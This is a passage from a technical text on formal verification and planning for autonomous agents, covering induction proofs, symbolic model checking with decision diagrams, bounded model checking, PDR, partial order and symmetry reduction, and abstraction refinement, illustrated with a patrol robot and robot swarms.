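If a system fits none of these classes, people can still try to prove that it works at every size. A proof by induction shows that a claim holds for the smallest size, and that whenever it holds for one size, it also holds for the next.

Suppose the robot drives east until it reaches a wall, then north until it reaches a wall, and stops. We can prove by induction that it ends up in the north-east corner of every empty floor. If there are no cells between the robot and the east wall, it has finished the eastward part. If it finishes that part from a distance of d cells, it also finishes from d + 1, because one step east brings it to distance d. The same argument covers the northward part. This short proof covers all floor sizes, although no algorithm can determine the outcome on all floor sizes for every robot.

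The undecidability result still limits this method. If every correct robot had a proof in some fixed, sound proof system, a program could search all proofs and all floors in parallel and would always find either a proof or a failure. This would solve the halting problem, so for any such proof system, some robots are correct on every floor but can't be proved correct. These robots may be very artificial, but nobody can tell in advance whether a particular robot is one of them.

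Induction over the number of agents often uses a network invariant, a single finite model that includes every behaviour of one agent and gains no new behaviour when another agent joins it. By induction, the invariant includes the behaviour of any number of agents, so one model check covers systems of every size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that such an invariant does not always exist and that finding one was not automatic.

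Researchers can also combine algorithms with proofs by hand. Rubin describes a project that used a game-solving algorithm to find a protocol by which k robots gather in one place on a ring of n cells. The algorithm could handle only small values of k and n, so the researchers proved by hand that the protocol works for all other values.

The main drawback of such proofs used to be the labour they required. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. The labour required has since fallen sharply. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A computer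 checked all the proofs.

The libraries' inputs vary in length, much as floors vary in size, and some of the guarantees hold only up to a fixed limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs, which pass inputs to the libraries, exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

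This limit makes the problem finite in theory, but it still allows more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs. That is too many to try one by one, so only a proof can cover them all. A size limit is easier to accept for software than for buildings, because a program can refuse any input that is too long.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) describes an even larger example, in which AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof about the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that describe how the processor works and what "secure" means, and the proof checker cannot verify that these lines are correct. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that searched for proofs worked on their own.

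Thus people mostly still have to decide what to prove and about which model. For the patrol robot, the trusted part would have to describe the floors, the wheels and the sensors.

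## Checking sets of states with logical formulas

A machine-checked proof about a software library covers far more inputs than anyone could list. A model checker can do something similar for a finite floor, without human help, by working with formulas instead of individual states. A formula stands for the set of states in which it is true. For example, "Door 3 is open" stands for half of the 20-door floor's 419 million states, and the formula would be the same length if the floor had 40 doors.

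Four yes-or-no variables describe each state of the 2 × 2 floor. Let e mean the robot is in the eastern column, s that it is in the southern row, u that the upper door is open and l that the lower door is open. The formula e ∧ s describes the states in which the robot is at the dock, which are four of the 16. "Or" joins two sets, "and" gives their overlap, and "not" gives everything outside a set.

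Formulas can also describe steps. Let a prime mark a variable's value after the step. If the doors never move, these equations describe the whole behaviour of the east-first robot:

- s′ = s ∨ (e ∧ u): the robot ends up in the southern row if it was already there, or if it was in the eastern column and the upper door was open.
- e′ = e ∨ ¬s ∨ l: it ends up in the eastern column unless it was in the south-west cell and the lower door was shut.
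- u′ = u and l′ = l: the doors stay as they are.

### Computing the reachable states

To find every state the robot can reach, the checker begins with the formula for the starting states and repeatedly adds their successors. It finds the successors by joining the current formula to the step equations with "and", then eliminating the unprimed variables. To eliminate a variable x, it makes two copies of the formula, one with x set to true and one with x set to false, and joins them with "or".

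| Round | Formula | States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¬e ∧ ¬s | 4 |
| 1 | ¬s | 8 |
| 2 | ¬s ∨ (e ∧ u) | 10 |
| 3 | ¬s ∨ (e ∧ u) | 10 |

The third round adds nothing, so the computation has reached a fixed point. If the top of the stairs were in the south-west cell, the checker would combine the result with ¬e ∧ s using "and". The combined formula would never be true, so G ¬stairs would hold for all four door settings.

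Twenty more fixed doors elsewhere in the building would raise the number of reachable states from 10 to about 10.5 million. The computation would still take three rounds and end with the same formula.

### Binary decision diagrams

A checker has to detect when two rounds produced the same set, even if the formulas look different. Most symbolic checkers therefore store each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD). A BDD is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the variables, always in the same order, and each path ends in "true" or "false".

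With the order s, e, u, l, a complete flowchart for the set ¬s ∨ (e ∧ u) has 15 questions and 16 end points. Two rules shrink it: merge parts that are identical, and skip any question whose two answers lead to the same place. Three questions remain:

1. Is the robot in the southern row? If not, the answer is "true".
2. Is it in the eastern column? If not, the answer is "false".
3. Is the upper door open? If so, the answer is "true", and otherwise "false".

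For a given order of variables, each set has exactly one such reduced diagram, so the checker can compare two sets by comparing their diagrams. It can also apply "and", "or" and "not" to the diagrams without listing the states.

Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) used this representation in *Symbolic Model Checking* for systems with 10²⁰ states, when methods that stored each state separately could handle about a million. Later refinements raised the record above 10¹²⁰. The method also suits an environment that is fixed but unknown. Bryant's *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary-Decision Diagrams* describes encoding the possible operating conditions as Boolean variables, like u and l for the small floor, and then evaluating the system for all of them together.

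### The order of the variables

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of its questions. Suppose a building has k entrances, each with an outer and an inner door, and the robot can get out if both doors of at least one entrance are open.

If the questions about each entrance's two doors are placed one after the other, the diagram needs 2k questions, because after each pair only whether that entrance was open matters. If the questions about all the outer doors come first, the diagram has to record which ones were open until it reaches the inner doors, so it needs 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 questions. For 20 entrances, the first order needs 40 questions and the second needs 2,097,150.

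Keeping related variables together is a good rule of thumb, and many tools also reorder the variables while they run. But Clarke and colleagues point out that some functions have diagrams of exponential size whatever the order. A standard example is the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers. Decision diagrams therefore work best when each part of the environment affects only a few others. If every door in a building depends on a complicated calculation over all the others, the diagrams can become too large to use.

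### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks for a counterexample of a limited length instead of computing all the reachable states. It makes a separate copy of the variables for each moment, x₀ to xₜ, and builds one formula:

Start(x₀) ∧ Step(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(xₜ₋₁, xₜ) ∧ Stairs(xₜ)

A satisfiability (SAT) solver then looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a run that ends at the stairs after t steps. If there are none, no such run exists. The checker tries t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

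For F dock, the formula instead describes a run that avoids the dock and whose last state equals an earlier one. For the east-first robot, no such run exists with t = 1, because its single step takes it from the north-west to the north-east cell. With t = 2 there are three copies of four variables, and the solver finds a solution in which u is false. This is the counterexample the labelling algorithm found, in which the robot pushes against the shut door for ever.

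The method suits large models whose faults appear after a few steps, because it never has to represent the whole set of reachable states. But a search up to 50 steps cannot rule out a fault at step 51. The search is complete only if it reaches the completeness threshold, a length within which every violated property has a counterexample. Clarke and colleagues note that the thresholds people can calculate are often very large. For example, if the robot uses a corridor of k cupboard doors as a binary counter, it may take about 2ᵏ steps to reach the stairs.

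### From a bound to a proof

Suppose the robot circles in a room, and a three-cell corridor leads from the room to the stairs. The controller never steers the robot into the corridor, but if someone put the robot there, it would drive on to the stairs.

A simple proof by induction would have to show that the robot starts in a safe state and that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state. The second part is false here, because the last corridor cell is safe but the next step leads to the stairs. The induction therefore fails, even though the robot can never reach that cell.

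k-induction assumes a longer safe history. It requires two checks, both of which a SAT solver can do:

- No run is at the stairs in any of its first k states.
- No sequence of k safe states, starting anywhere, leads to the stairs in the next step.

For k = 3, the second check fails because of the three corridor cells. For k = 4, it succeeds because no other state leads into the corridor, so the method proves G ¬stairs for runs of every length. A corridor of 1,000 cells would need k = 1,001 and a much longer formula. If the robot could also wait in the corridor, no k would be enough unless the checker required the k states to be different. With that requirement, the method eventually succeeds for every safe finite system, but k can be very large.

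A better argument uses the formula "the robot is in the room", which is true at the start, stays true after every step, and is false if the robot is on the stairs. A formula with these three properties is an inductive invariant, and it proves safety for any number of steps.

Property-directed reachability (PDR), which Aaron Bradley introduced under the name IC3, searches for an invariant automatically. It maintains a series of formulas F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. F₀ describes the starting states, and each later Fᵢ covers every state reachable within i steps, and possibly other states.

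1. The SAT solver looks for a state in the latest formula from which one step leads to the stairs. It finds the last corridor cell, with some particular setting of all the doors.
2. The checker asks whether any state in the previous formula leads there. If it can trace predecessors all the way back to the start, it has found a real counterexample.
3. If it can't, it excludes the state, along with as many similar states as possible. The door settings turn out not to matter, and neither does the position in the corridor. What remains is "the robot is not in the corridor or at the stairs".
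4. When two neighbouring formulas in the series become the same, that formula is an inductive invariant.

Each PDR query to the solver covers a single step, so the formulas do not grow with the length of the run. If the model has a variable that records whether the agent is in the corridor or at the stairs, a corridor of 1,000 cells is no harder to check than one of three. PDR works well when a short formula separates the reachable states from the dangerous ones, but it can be very slow when no such formula exists.

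The structure of a model can make such a formula easier to find. *SecIC3* (2026) adapts PDR to hardware security, to check whether secret data can affect what an outsider sees. The checker runs two copies of the system side by side, as in the twin model for diagnosing faults. *SecIC3* uses the symmetry between the copies and suggests formulas stating that parts of them are equal. On ten hardware designs, this made proofs up to 49.3 times faster, or extended the bound reached within an hour by up to 41 clock cycles.

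### Planning as satisfiability

Planning as satisfiability uses the formula of bounded model checking, but replaces the stairs with the dock and adds the robot's actions as free variables. Any solution then contains a plan. On the small floor with the upper door shut and the lower one open, there is no solution for t = 1, and for t = 2 the solver returns "south, east". The approach suits deterministic environments with a known start and fairly short plans. Like bounded model checking, it cannot show that no plan exists unless there is a known limit on the plan lengths it must try.

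If the doors' settings are unknown, the solver can choose them. It may then assume that the upper door is open and return "east, south", which is only a weak plan. Finding a plan that works in every setting requires a formula of the form "there are actions such that, for all door settings, the robot docks". Solvers for such quantified formulas exist, but the general problem is PSPACE-complete rather than NP-complete.

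### Strong plans and belief states

Decision diagrams can handle "for all" directly. Each round of the backward search for a strong plan must find the states in which some action is certain to lead into the set already found. *Conditional planning* calculates these states by manipulating formulas. To require that a formula hold for both values of a variable x, it sets x to true in one copy of the formula and to false in another, then joins the two copies with "and".

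On the floor with the draught, where only the upper door moves, e, s and u describe the state. The rounds of the earlier search then become four formulas:

| Round | States with a strong plan | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | e ∧ s | 2 |
| 1 | s ∨ (e ∧ u) | 5 |
| 2 | s ∨ ¬e ∨ u | 7 |
| 3 | true | 8 |

In round 2, for example, going south from the starting cell leads to a state that satisfies the round 1 formula whether u is then true or false. Going east does so only if u is true. The final set contains every state, so its diagram has no questions.

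A belief state without probabilities is also a set of states, so a diagram can represent it. Suppose a lamp lights when an even number of ten doors are open. An agent that sees only the lit lamp has a belief state containing 512 possible door settings. The diagram for this set needs only 19 decision nodes, because it tracks only whether the number of open doors counted so far is even or odd.

*Conditional planning* illustrates a search over beliefs with sorting networks, which sort numbers by a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each comparison swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. The planner cannot observe the numbers, so one sequence must work for every input. For three inputs that are each 0 or 1, the initial belief has eight states. Comparing the second and third inputs leaves six, comparing the first and third leaves five, and comparing the first and second leaves the four sorted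 ones. Any sequence that sorts every input of zeros and ones also sorts arbitrary numbers, by a theorem about these networks, so checking the eight states proves the plan correct for any three numbers.

Diagrams make each belief smaller but do not reduce the number of beliefs, which can still be doubly exponential, so the planner needs a good estimate of which belief to explore next. The distance to the goal from the worst state in the belief can be badly misleading, because it ignores that the agent must take the same action in states it cannot tell apart.

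### Five model checkers and one drone

*Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions* (Dinh and Holvoet, 2020) compares these methods on a drone that inspects pylons. The drone's policy is a table that assigns some of 17 actions to each of 221,184 combinations of 16 variables, such as battery level and the state of the radio link. Dinh and Holvoet first compressed the table into one formula per action.

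At first, the model let every variable change to any value at any step. Whenever a checker found a counterexample that relied on unrealistic behaviour, the researchers added an assumption about the environment, for example that the drone will eventually be flying if it keeps trying to take off. They repeated this until the property held. The proof covers every environment that satisfies these assumptions, some of which are strong, such as the assumption that the radio link never breaks completely.

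| Checker | Method | Time per property, full policy |
|---|---|---|
| NuSMV | decision diagrams | 0.02 to 0.6 seconds |
| Alloy | bounded, 50 steps | 1 to 4 seconds |
| ProB, SPIN, TLC | states stored one by one | no proof within 20 minutes |

Dinh and Holvoet attribute the three failures to state explosion, but 221,184 states is well below the million that basic checking can handle. The number of possible steps between states is probably a better explanation. If any combination can follow any other, there are about 49 billion possible steps, but a formula can represent them all by placing no restrictions on which combination comes next. Very unpredictable environments can therefore be easy for symbolic methods if the unpredictability has no complicated pattern.

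Alloy's results are weaker than NuSMV's because a violation could take more than 50 steps to appear. The study also covers only one policy, and the researchers do not claim that their models were the best possible for each tool.

### Recent competition results

*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) describes a larger test, on hardware designs. Each tool had an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per task. On safety properties of models made of single bits, the winner was rIC3, which is built around PDR. It solved 274 of 330 tasks, 175 with proofs and 99 with counterexamples. A 2020 version of an earlier winner solved 255, so five years of development made a modest difference on this selection of tasks. On liveness properties, the best tool solved 220 of 264 tasks. Across both categories, 86 of the 594 tasks went unsolved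 by any tool.

The organisers had removed 5,412 of the 20,532 available tasks because every participant could solve them within ten seconds, so these rates understate what the tools can do on typical designs.

The checkers also had to support their answers with evidence. For a safety proof, the evidence was a certificate based on an inductive invariant, which a separate program could check. Nine of 992 proof certificates and 23 of 833 counterexamples were incorrect. Checking everything took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours to find the answers. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (2025) found that rIC3 beat the older checker ABC, which produces no certificates, even when rIC3's time included the checking.

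Certificates matter for an agent's safety case because they remove the need to trust a complicated model checker. They also make it safer to let AI modify the checker. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) uses language models to rewrite the rules of thumb that guide a PDR program, and checks the proofs and counterexamples that each new version produces.

### Why probabilities often spoil the compression

A diagram is small when many states have the same answer. In a stochastic environment, each state's answer is a number, and the diagram needs a separate end point for each distinct number.

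Suppose the robot's route leads through 20 doors. An open door lets the robot through, and a shut door i opens in time with probability pᵢ. The probability of docking is the product of the pᵢ of all the shut doors. If every pᵢ is positive, docking is possible from every state, and the diagram for the set of states where docking is possible has no questions. A diagram for the probabilities can be much larger. If all the pᵢ are equal, only the number of shut doors matters, so there are 21 different probabilities and the diagram has 210 questions. But if the pᵢ all differ, each of the 1,048,576 door settings can have its own probability, and the diagram is then no smaller than a list.

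Approximation can make this worse. A checker that applies the equations repeatedly gets new numbers in every round, and rounding errors can give different values to states whose true probabilities are equal.

The model itself often stays compact because the same few probabilities occur in many steps. One of PRISM's methods therefore stores the steps in a diagram but the results in an ordinary list, which still needs one number per state. Diagrams remain suitable for checking whether the robot docks with probability 1, because the answer for each state is yes or no.

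Probabilities create a different problem for SAT solvers. One solution is enough to refute G ¬stairs, but to calculate how likely the robot is to reach the stairs, a checker has to add up the probabilities of all the runs that lead there. Counting solutions in this way is generally much harder than finding one.

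## Leaving out redundant orderings and symmetric states

A checker that stores states one by one, rather than using formulas to handle many together, can still save work by skipping states that cannot change the answer.

Suppose ten doors each close once, on separate timers that can go off in any order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each set of closed doors. If we only want to check the final state, when all ten doors have closed, a single order is enough, and it passes through 11 states. For twenty doors, the full model has 1,048,576 states, and a single order passes through 21.

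### Independent actions

One order can stand for all the others because the closings are independent. Two actions are independent if, whenever both are possible, neither disables the other and both orders lead to the same state. Closing door 3 and closing door 7 meet this definition, but closing a door and walking through it do not, because the robot can't walk through a closed door.

A shared record can also make actions dependent. Suppose the building logs the order in which the doors close, and the robot later uses the log. Different orders then lead to different states, so the 1,024 states become 9,864,101, one for each possible log.

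Testing whether two actions are independent in every state would require building the full state space, which this method is meant to avoid. Tools therefore apply a cautious test to the model's description, such as checking that the two actions share no variables. This test can miss independent pairs, which makes the reduction smaller but causes no errors.

### Choosing which actions to explore

Partial order reduction explores only some of the possible actions in each state and postpones the rest. The explored actions form an ample set. Jamroga, Penczek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Partial Order Reductions for Strategic Ability*, use conditions that come from earlier work on temporal logic. In plain words, they are:

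- If any action is possible, the set contains at least one possible action.
- On every run from this state, no action that depends on a member of the set happens before some member has happened.
- If the set leaves out a possible action, its members do not change any fact that the property mentions.
- Every cycle in the reduced model contains at least one state in which the checker explores all possible actions.

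An action is visible if it changes a fact that the property mentions. Suppose the claim is that door 3 always closes before door 7. The two closings are independent, but a checker that explored only one order could wrongly confirm the claim. The condition on visible actions prevents this by requiring the checker to try both orders for doors 3 and 7. The checker can still close the other eight doors first in a fixed order, which makes 12 states in total. If the property mentions j of the ten doors, the reduced model has 2ʲ + 10 − j states, so there is no reduction when the property mentions all ten.

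The condition on cycles prevents the checker from putting off an action forever. Suppose the robot is about to step onto the stairs while a lamp keeps switching on and off. Switching the lamp is independent of the robot's step and does not affect G ¬stairs, so exploring only the lamp's switching satisfies the other conditions. Without the condition on cycles, a checker could switch the lamp on and off, return to the first state and stop. It would wrongly report that the robot never reaches the stairs, because it never explored the robot's step. *The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction* (2019) calls this the action-ignoring problem. The condition on cycles forces the checker to explore the robot's step in at least one of the lamp's two states, and it then finds the violation.

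Together, the conditions ensure that every run of the full system has a counterpart in the reduced model with the same sequence of relevant facts. The counterpart may spend more or fewer steps in each situation, so the reduction preserves LTL formulas only if they do not use the "next step" operator. CTL formulas can also distinguish runs by the choices still open at each point. A reduction for CTL therefore has to keep more runs and usually saves less.

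The conditions often allow several different sets. *Stubborn Transaction Reduction (with Proofs)* (2018) notes that finding the smallest one is NP-complete for stubborn sets, a closely related method, so tools rely on rules of thumb. Even choosing the smallest set in each state does not always produce the smallest model.

### Stubborn sets in planning

A planner can also leave out redundant orderings, as long as it keeps at least one plan. Suppose two robots are in separate corridors, each ten steps from its own dock. They have 121 joint positions, but the planner can visit only 21 of them by bringing the first robot to its dock before moving the second.

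Planners usually do this with stubborn sets, which Antti Valmari introduced for model checking in 1989. Winterer, Alkhazraji and colleagues (2017), in *Stubborn Sets for Fully Observable Nondeterministic Planning*, give these rules for deterministic actions:

1. The set includes at least one action from every plan that leads from the current state to the goal.
2. If an action in the set is not yet possible, the set also includes a group of actions of which at least one has to come first.
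3. If an action in the set is possible, the set also includes every action that it interferes with.

The planner then tries only the actions in the set that are currently possible. In the corridors, it can start building the set from the first robot's final step onto its dock. That step requires the one before it, and so on back to the robot's next step, which does not interfere with the second robot. *A Stubborn Set Algorithm for Optimal Planning* shows that this kind of pruning can reduce the search while preserving an optimal plan.

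If actions have uncertain outcomes, the same rules can remove every plan. In a simplified version of an example from Winterer and colleagues, a robot has to take a lift. It can call a lift once, and either the east or the west lift arrives. It must also go to one of the two doors and cannot change sides afterwards, so the sensible plan is to call first and then go to the lift that arrived.

The rules for deterministic actions lead to a different choice. Every plan ends with a lift ride, and the robot must be at the right door to board, so the set contains "go east" and "go west". Neither action interferes with calling a lift, so the planner postpones the call. The robot then has to choose a side before it knows which lift will come, and no plan that starts this way is certain to succeed.

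Two actions can thus lead to the same states in either order and still not be interchangeable, because the agent uses the outcome of one to choose the other. Winterer and colleagues add a rule that the set must include any action with uncertain outcomes, unless the planner could insert the chosen action before it without spoiling any plan. Going east first would spoil the plans that use the west lift, so the set must include calling a lift. They proved that a search with this rule still finds a strong cyclic plan whenever one exists.

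In their experiments, the savings were small. The planner had 30 minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory for each of 845 tasks.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 523 |
| Strong stubborn sets | 522 |
| Weak stubborn sets | 529 |
| Symmetry | 526 |
| Weak stubborn sets and symmetry | 532 |
| The same, without actions that cannot lead to the goal | 538 |
| PRP, a different planner | 808 |

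Weak stubborn sets use a less restrictive definition of interference. *On Weak Stubborn Sets in Classical Planning* (Sievers and Wehrle, 2021) points out that recent planning research had used this name for sets that are not weak in Valmari's original sense. Weak stubborn sets reduced the search exponentially in part of one domain, but in others calculating them took more time than it saved. Choosing a better planner made far more difference. PRP runs a planner for deterministic problems many times and generalises its plans into a policy.

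### What agents can bring about

Partial order reduction can also help with questions about ability, such as whether a robot has a policy that keeps it off the stairs whatever the other agents do. Jamroga and colleagues proved that the conditions on ample sets still work for such questions, provided each agent decides only from its own local state. The checker must also treat as visible every action of the agents whose abilities are in question.

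Partial observability makes it easier to leave out redundant orderings. An agent's local state changes only when the agent takes part in an event. If an agent takes part in the same events in the same order in two runs, it cannot distinguish them, so its policy allows both or neither. The checker can therefore drop one of them without favouring any policy.

This argument fails if the agent sees the whole state. Suppose a robot shuts door 1 only while door 2 is open, and someone else may shut door 2 at any time. Door 1 can close before door 2, but never after it. A reduced model that keeps only the order "door 2, then door 1" would omit the run in which both doors close. A robot that cannot see door 2 cannot follow this policy. The argument also fails if all agents move at the same time, because one agent's action can then directly change the result of another's.

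In *Asynchronous Agents with Perfect Recall*, Gurov, Jamroga and colleagues (2024) extended the result to agents that remember all their past local states. Checking the abilities of such agents is undecidable in general, so a smaller model makes the problem easier in some cases but does not solve it. The earlier work's definition of ability wrongly counted some losing policies as winning and some winning ones as losing. Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk (2020) corrected the definition and proved that the reduction still works.

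The savings depend heavily on the system. Jamroga and colleagues used the model checker Spin to test the reduction on trains that share a tunnel. The full model grew exponentially with the number of trains, while the reduced model grew only linearly, because what the trains do outside the tunnel hardly matters. In a model of an election with seven voters and someone trying to coerce them, the reduction removed 62% of the states. Even that can save a lot of time, since deciding whether a suitable policy exists is NP-complete in the size of the model.

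### Exchanging identical agents

Symmetry reduction merges states that differ only in which of several identical agents is where. If robot 1 is at the dock and robot 2 is in the corridor, swapping them does not affect whether a property such as "no two robots are ever at the dock together" holds, because any run from the original state corresponds to a run from the swapped state with the robots' names exchanged. Unlike partial order reduction, symmetry reduction does not change the number of steps, so it also preserves formulas with "in the next step".

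It is then enough to count how many agents are in each local state. Twenty agents with four local states each have 4²⁰ joint states, or about 10¹². The number of ways to divide twenty identical agents among four local states is

(23 · 22 · 21) / (3 · 2 · 1) = 1,771.

For forty agents, the count rises to only 12,341, while the number of joint states rises to about 10²⁴.

Merging helps much less if each agent has many local states, because r agents can be exchanged in r! ways and merging can reduce the number of states by at most that factor. For two patrol robots on the 10 × 10 floor with ten doors, it reduces 164 million states to 82 million. Each robot has 400 local states, so with twenty robots there are still about 7 · 10³³ ways to distribute them among those states after merging, without counting the doors.

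### A result for swarms of every size

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, simplify the counts further. Their model tracks each robot mentioned in the property individually. For the rest, it records only which local states contain at least one of them. With four local states, there are 15 possible records, whether there are 20 robots or 20,000.

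When a robot leaves a local state, the record does not show whether others remain there, so the model allows both possibilities. The model therefore includes everything a real swarm of any size can do, and perhaps more. A property that holds in the model holds for every swarm, but a violation found in the model may be one that no real swarm could produce.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied the method to the swarm algorithm that Dixon and colleagues had tested, which worked with two robots but failed with three. Larger swarms might have stayed together better, since each robot would have more potential neighbours. They modelled the robots on a 5 × 5 grid with opposite edges joined, and checked whether each robot knows it will be connected to the others again and again.

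The property failed in the simplified model, but that result was inconclusive, so the tool searched for a cutoff and found one at three robots in about nine minutes. Checking three robots took 15 seconds and 177,243 states, and the property failed. It therefore fails for every swarm of three or more on this grid. The model has no collision avoidance, so this result may not hold if robots cannot pass through each other. A direct check took 197 seconds for five robots and did not finish for seven.

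### Savings in practice

Measurements on a wider range of models are less encouraging than examples like the trains, which suggest that these methods can defeat state explosion. Pelánek's *Fighting State Space Explosion* (2008) reviews more than 100 papers and summarises tests of several techniques on publicly available models. The table shows how much memory each technique needed compared with a full search.

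| Technique | Memory still needed | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Partial order reduction | 5–90% | some models |
| Symmetry reduction | 8–50% | a few symmetric models |
| Merging successive steps into one | 50–95% | similar models to partial order reduction |
| Ignoring variables that no longer matter | 10–90% | nearly all models |

No single technique reduced memory use to much below 5% of its original level on realistic models. Adding four or five doors to the patrol robot's environment would cancel even that twentyfold reduction, and adding one door would cancel a reduction to 50%.

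Papers often reported better results, but Pelánek found that the most dramatic tended to come from weak experiments. Many used simple models with unrealistically large parameters, and only about 40% compared their technique with similar ones. Pelánek advised practitioners to combine many simple techniques instead of looking for the best one. For example, two unrelated techniques that each leave 30% of the states could together leave 9%.

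These figures are for checkers that store states one by one, and the tools have changed since 2008. But the savings still depend on how much independence or symmetry a system has, and real buildings and teams of robots often have little of either.

### Roles, floor plans and shared information

Giving agents different roles quickly removes the benefit of symmetry, because the checker can then swap only agents that have the same role. The table shows the effect for twenty agents with four local states each.

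| Which agents are identical | States |
|---|---|
| All twenty | 1,771 |
| All except one that the property names | 6,160 |
| Two groups of ten | 81,796 |
| Five groups of four | 52,521,875 |
| None | 1,099,511,627,776 |

Robots that start with identical software may still not be interchangeable. If each robot has its own home dock or gives way to robots with a lower number, exchanging two robots changes what happens next.

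Floor plans have symmetries too, but fewer. An empty square floor looks the same after any of eight rotations and reflections, so merging symmetric states reduces their number by at most a factor of eight. A dock in one corner leaves only the reflection along the diagonal through that corner, and a single inner wall can remove that as well.

The controller can also break a symmetry of the building. Reflecting the 2 × 2 floor across the diagonal from the start to the dock swaps the two doors. A planner looking for a policy can use this symmetry to merge the 16 states into ten, but a checker cannot do the same for the east-first robot, because that robot always tries the upper door.

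Partial order reduction loses its benefit when agents continually affect each other. In the swarm, for example, one robot's move can make another turn round, so the order of their moves matters.

How many orderings the checker can leave out depends largely on what the patrol robot can see. If the robot senses only its own cell, closing a distant door does not affect its next move, so the checker can often postpone the closing until the robot gets there. If the robot has a live feed from every door and uses it to choose its route, any door that closes may change its next move, so the checker has to explore the closing of every door along with each move.

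## Abstraction: checking a smaller model

Abstraction can still help when every door may affect the robot's next move, because it merges states even if they differ in ways that may matter. This can make the model far smaller, but some of the checker's results may be inconclusive.

*Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) describes the usual construction, existential abstraction. Each abstract state represents a set of original states. The abstract model has a step from abstract state A to abstract state B if some original state in A has a step to some original state in B. An abstract state is a starting state if it contains an original starting state, and a bad state if it contains an original bad state. If the controller is a neural network, finding the abstract steps requires bounds on its outputs over whole sets of states.

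Every original run then has a counterpart in the abstract model. If no abstract run reaches a bad state, no original run does either, so a proof of G ¬stairs in the abstract model also holds for the original system. A violation in the abstract model may not exist in the original, because an abstract run can arrive at one of the original states in a merged state and leave from another. A counterexample is spurious if the original system cannot perform the run.

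### A robot that must get back to its charger

Suppose the patrol robot works on an open 100 × 100 floor with a charger in one corner. Each step moves it one cell and uses one unit of battery. The battery holds 396 units, enough to reach the far corner and return. Let d be the robot's distance from the charger and b its remaining battery. The robot moves outward only if b ≥ d + 2, which covers the move and the longer way back. Otherwise it moves one cell closer, and at the charger it recharges fully. The model does not fix the patrol route, so the robot may also turn back early. It is stranded if b = 0 and d > 0. With 10,000 cells and 397 battery levels, the model has 3.97 million states.

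Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) starts with a coarse abstraction and adds detail only where a spurious counterexample shows the need for it:

1. Check the property on the abstract model. If it holds there, it holds in the original.
2. If the checker finds a violation, test whether the original system can perform the same run.
3. If it can, report the violation. If it can't, add a predicate (a yes-or-no statement about the state) that rules out the run, and check again.

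A simple first abstraction drops some variables, which *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) calls making them "invisible". If we drop the battery, each cell becomes one abstract state that contains all 397 battery levels, including zero. The checker therefore reports that the robot can leave the charger and be stranded one step later. The real robot still has 395 units at that point, so the run is spurious.

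One way to find a new predicate is to work backwards from the bad states. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) uses weakest preconditions, which are the exact conditions under which the next steps avoid a bad state. For the robot, the first predicate is "b ≥ 1 or d = 0", meaning it is not stranded now. The checker then finds a longer spurious run, in which the robot is two cells out with one unit left and gets stranded on the way back. The next predicates are "b ≥ 2 or d ≤ 1" and "b ≥ 3 or d ≤ 2". The process ends after 198 such predicates on this floor, one for each possible distance, but it never ends on a floor of unknown size.

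All these predicates together amount to b ≥ d, "the battery is at least the distance to the charger". That predicate alone is enough for a proof:

- At the charger d = 0, so b ≥ d.
- An outward step needs b ≥ d + 2, so afterwards the battery is at least d + 1, the new distance.
- An inward step reduces both numbers by one.
- A stranded robot has b = 0 and d > 0, which contradicts b ≥ d.

The abstract model now has two states, one where b ≥ d and one where b < d, and the robot never leaves the first. The proof does not depend on the size of the floor or the capacity of the battery, so it holds for open floors of every size. An abstraction that records only whether the battery is empty, like those used in some methods for finding general plans, could not express b ≥ d.

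The proof depends on a dry floor. If the wheels can slip, a step toward the charger can use a unit of battery without bringing the robot any closer. In a genuine counterexample, a robot that has gone out as far as its rule allows slips once on the way back and is stranded one cell from the charger.

A tool can sometimes find b ≥ d directly by Craig interpolation. It describes the spurious run by a formula that no values can satisfy, and splits the formula in two at some moment of the run. An interpolant is a statement about the variables at that moment which follows from the first part and contradicts the second. For the run that fails two cells out, "b = 394", "b ≥ 2 or d ≤ 1" and "b ≥ d" are all interpolants. Each removes this run, but only b ≥ d ends the search. The tool's solver has to prove the contradiction, and its proof determines which interpolant the tool gets. According to Rümmer,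 the results are often useful because such a proof tends to involve only the facts needed to avoid the error, so the interpolant leaves out irrelevant detail.

Predicates can cause their own state explosion, since k predicates give up to 2ᵏ abstract states. *Heuristics for Selecting Predicates for Partial Predicate Abstraction* (2018) reports that trying new predicates one at a time led to conclusive results more often than adding them all at once. Many newer tools build only the part of the abstract model they reach and keep a separate set of predicates for each point in the program.

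### Exact and one-sided merging

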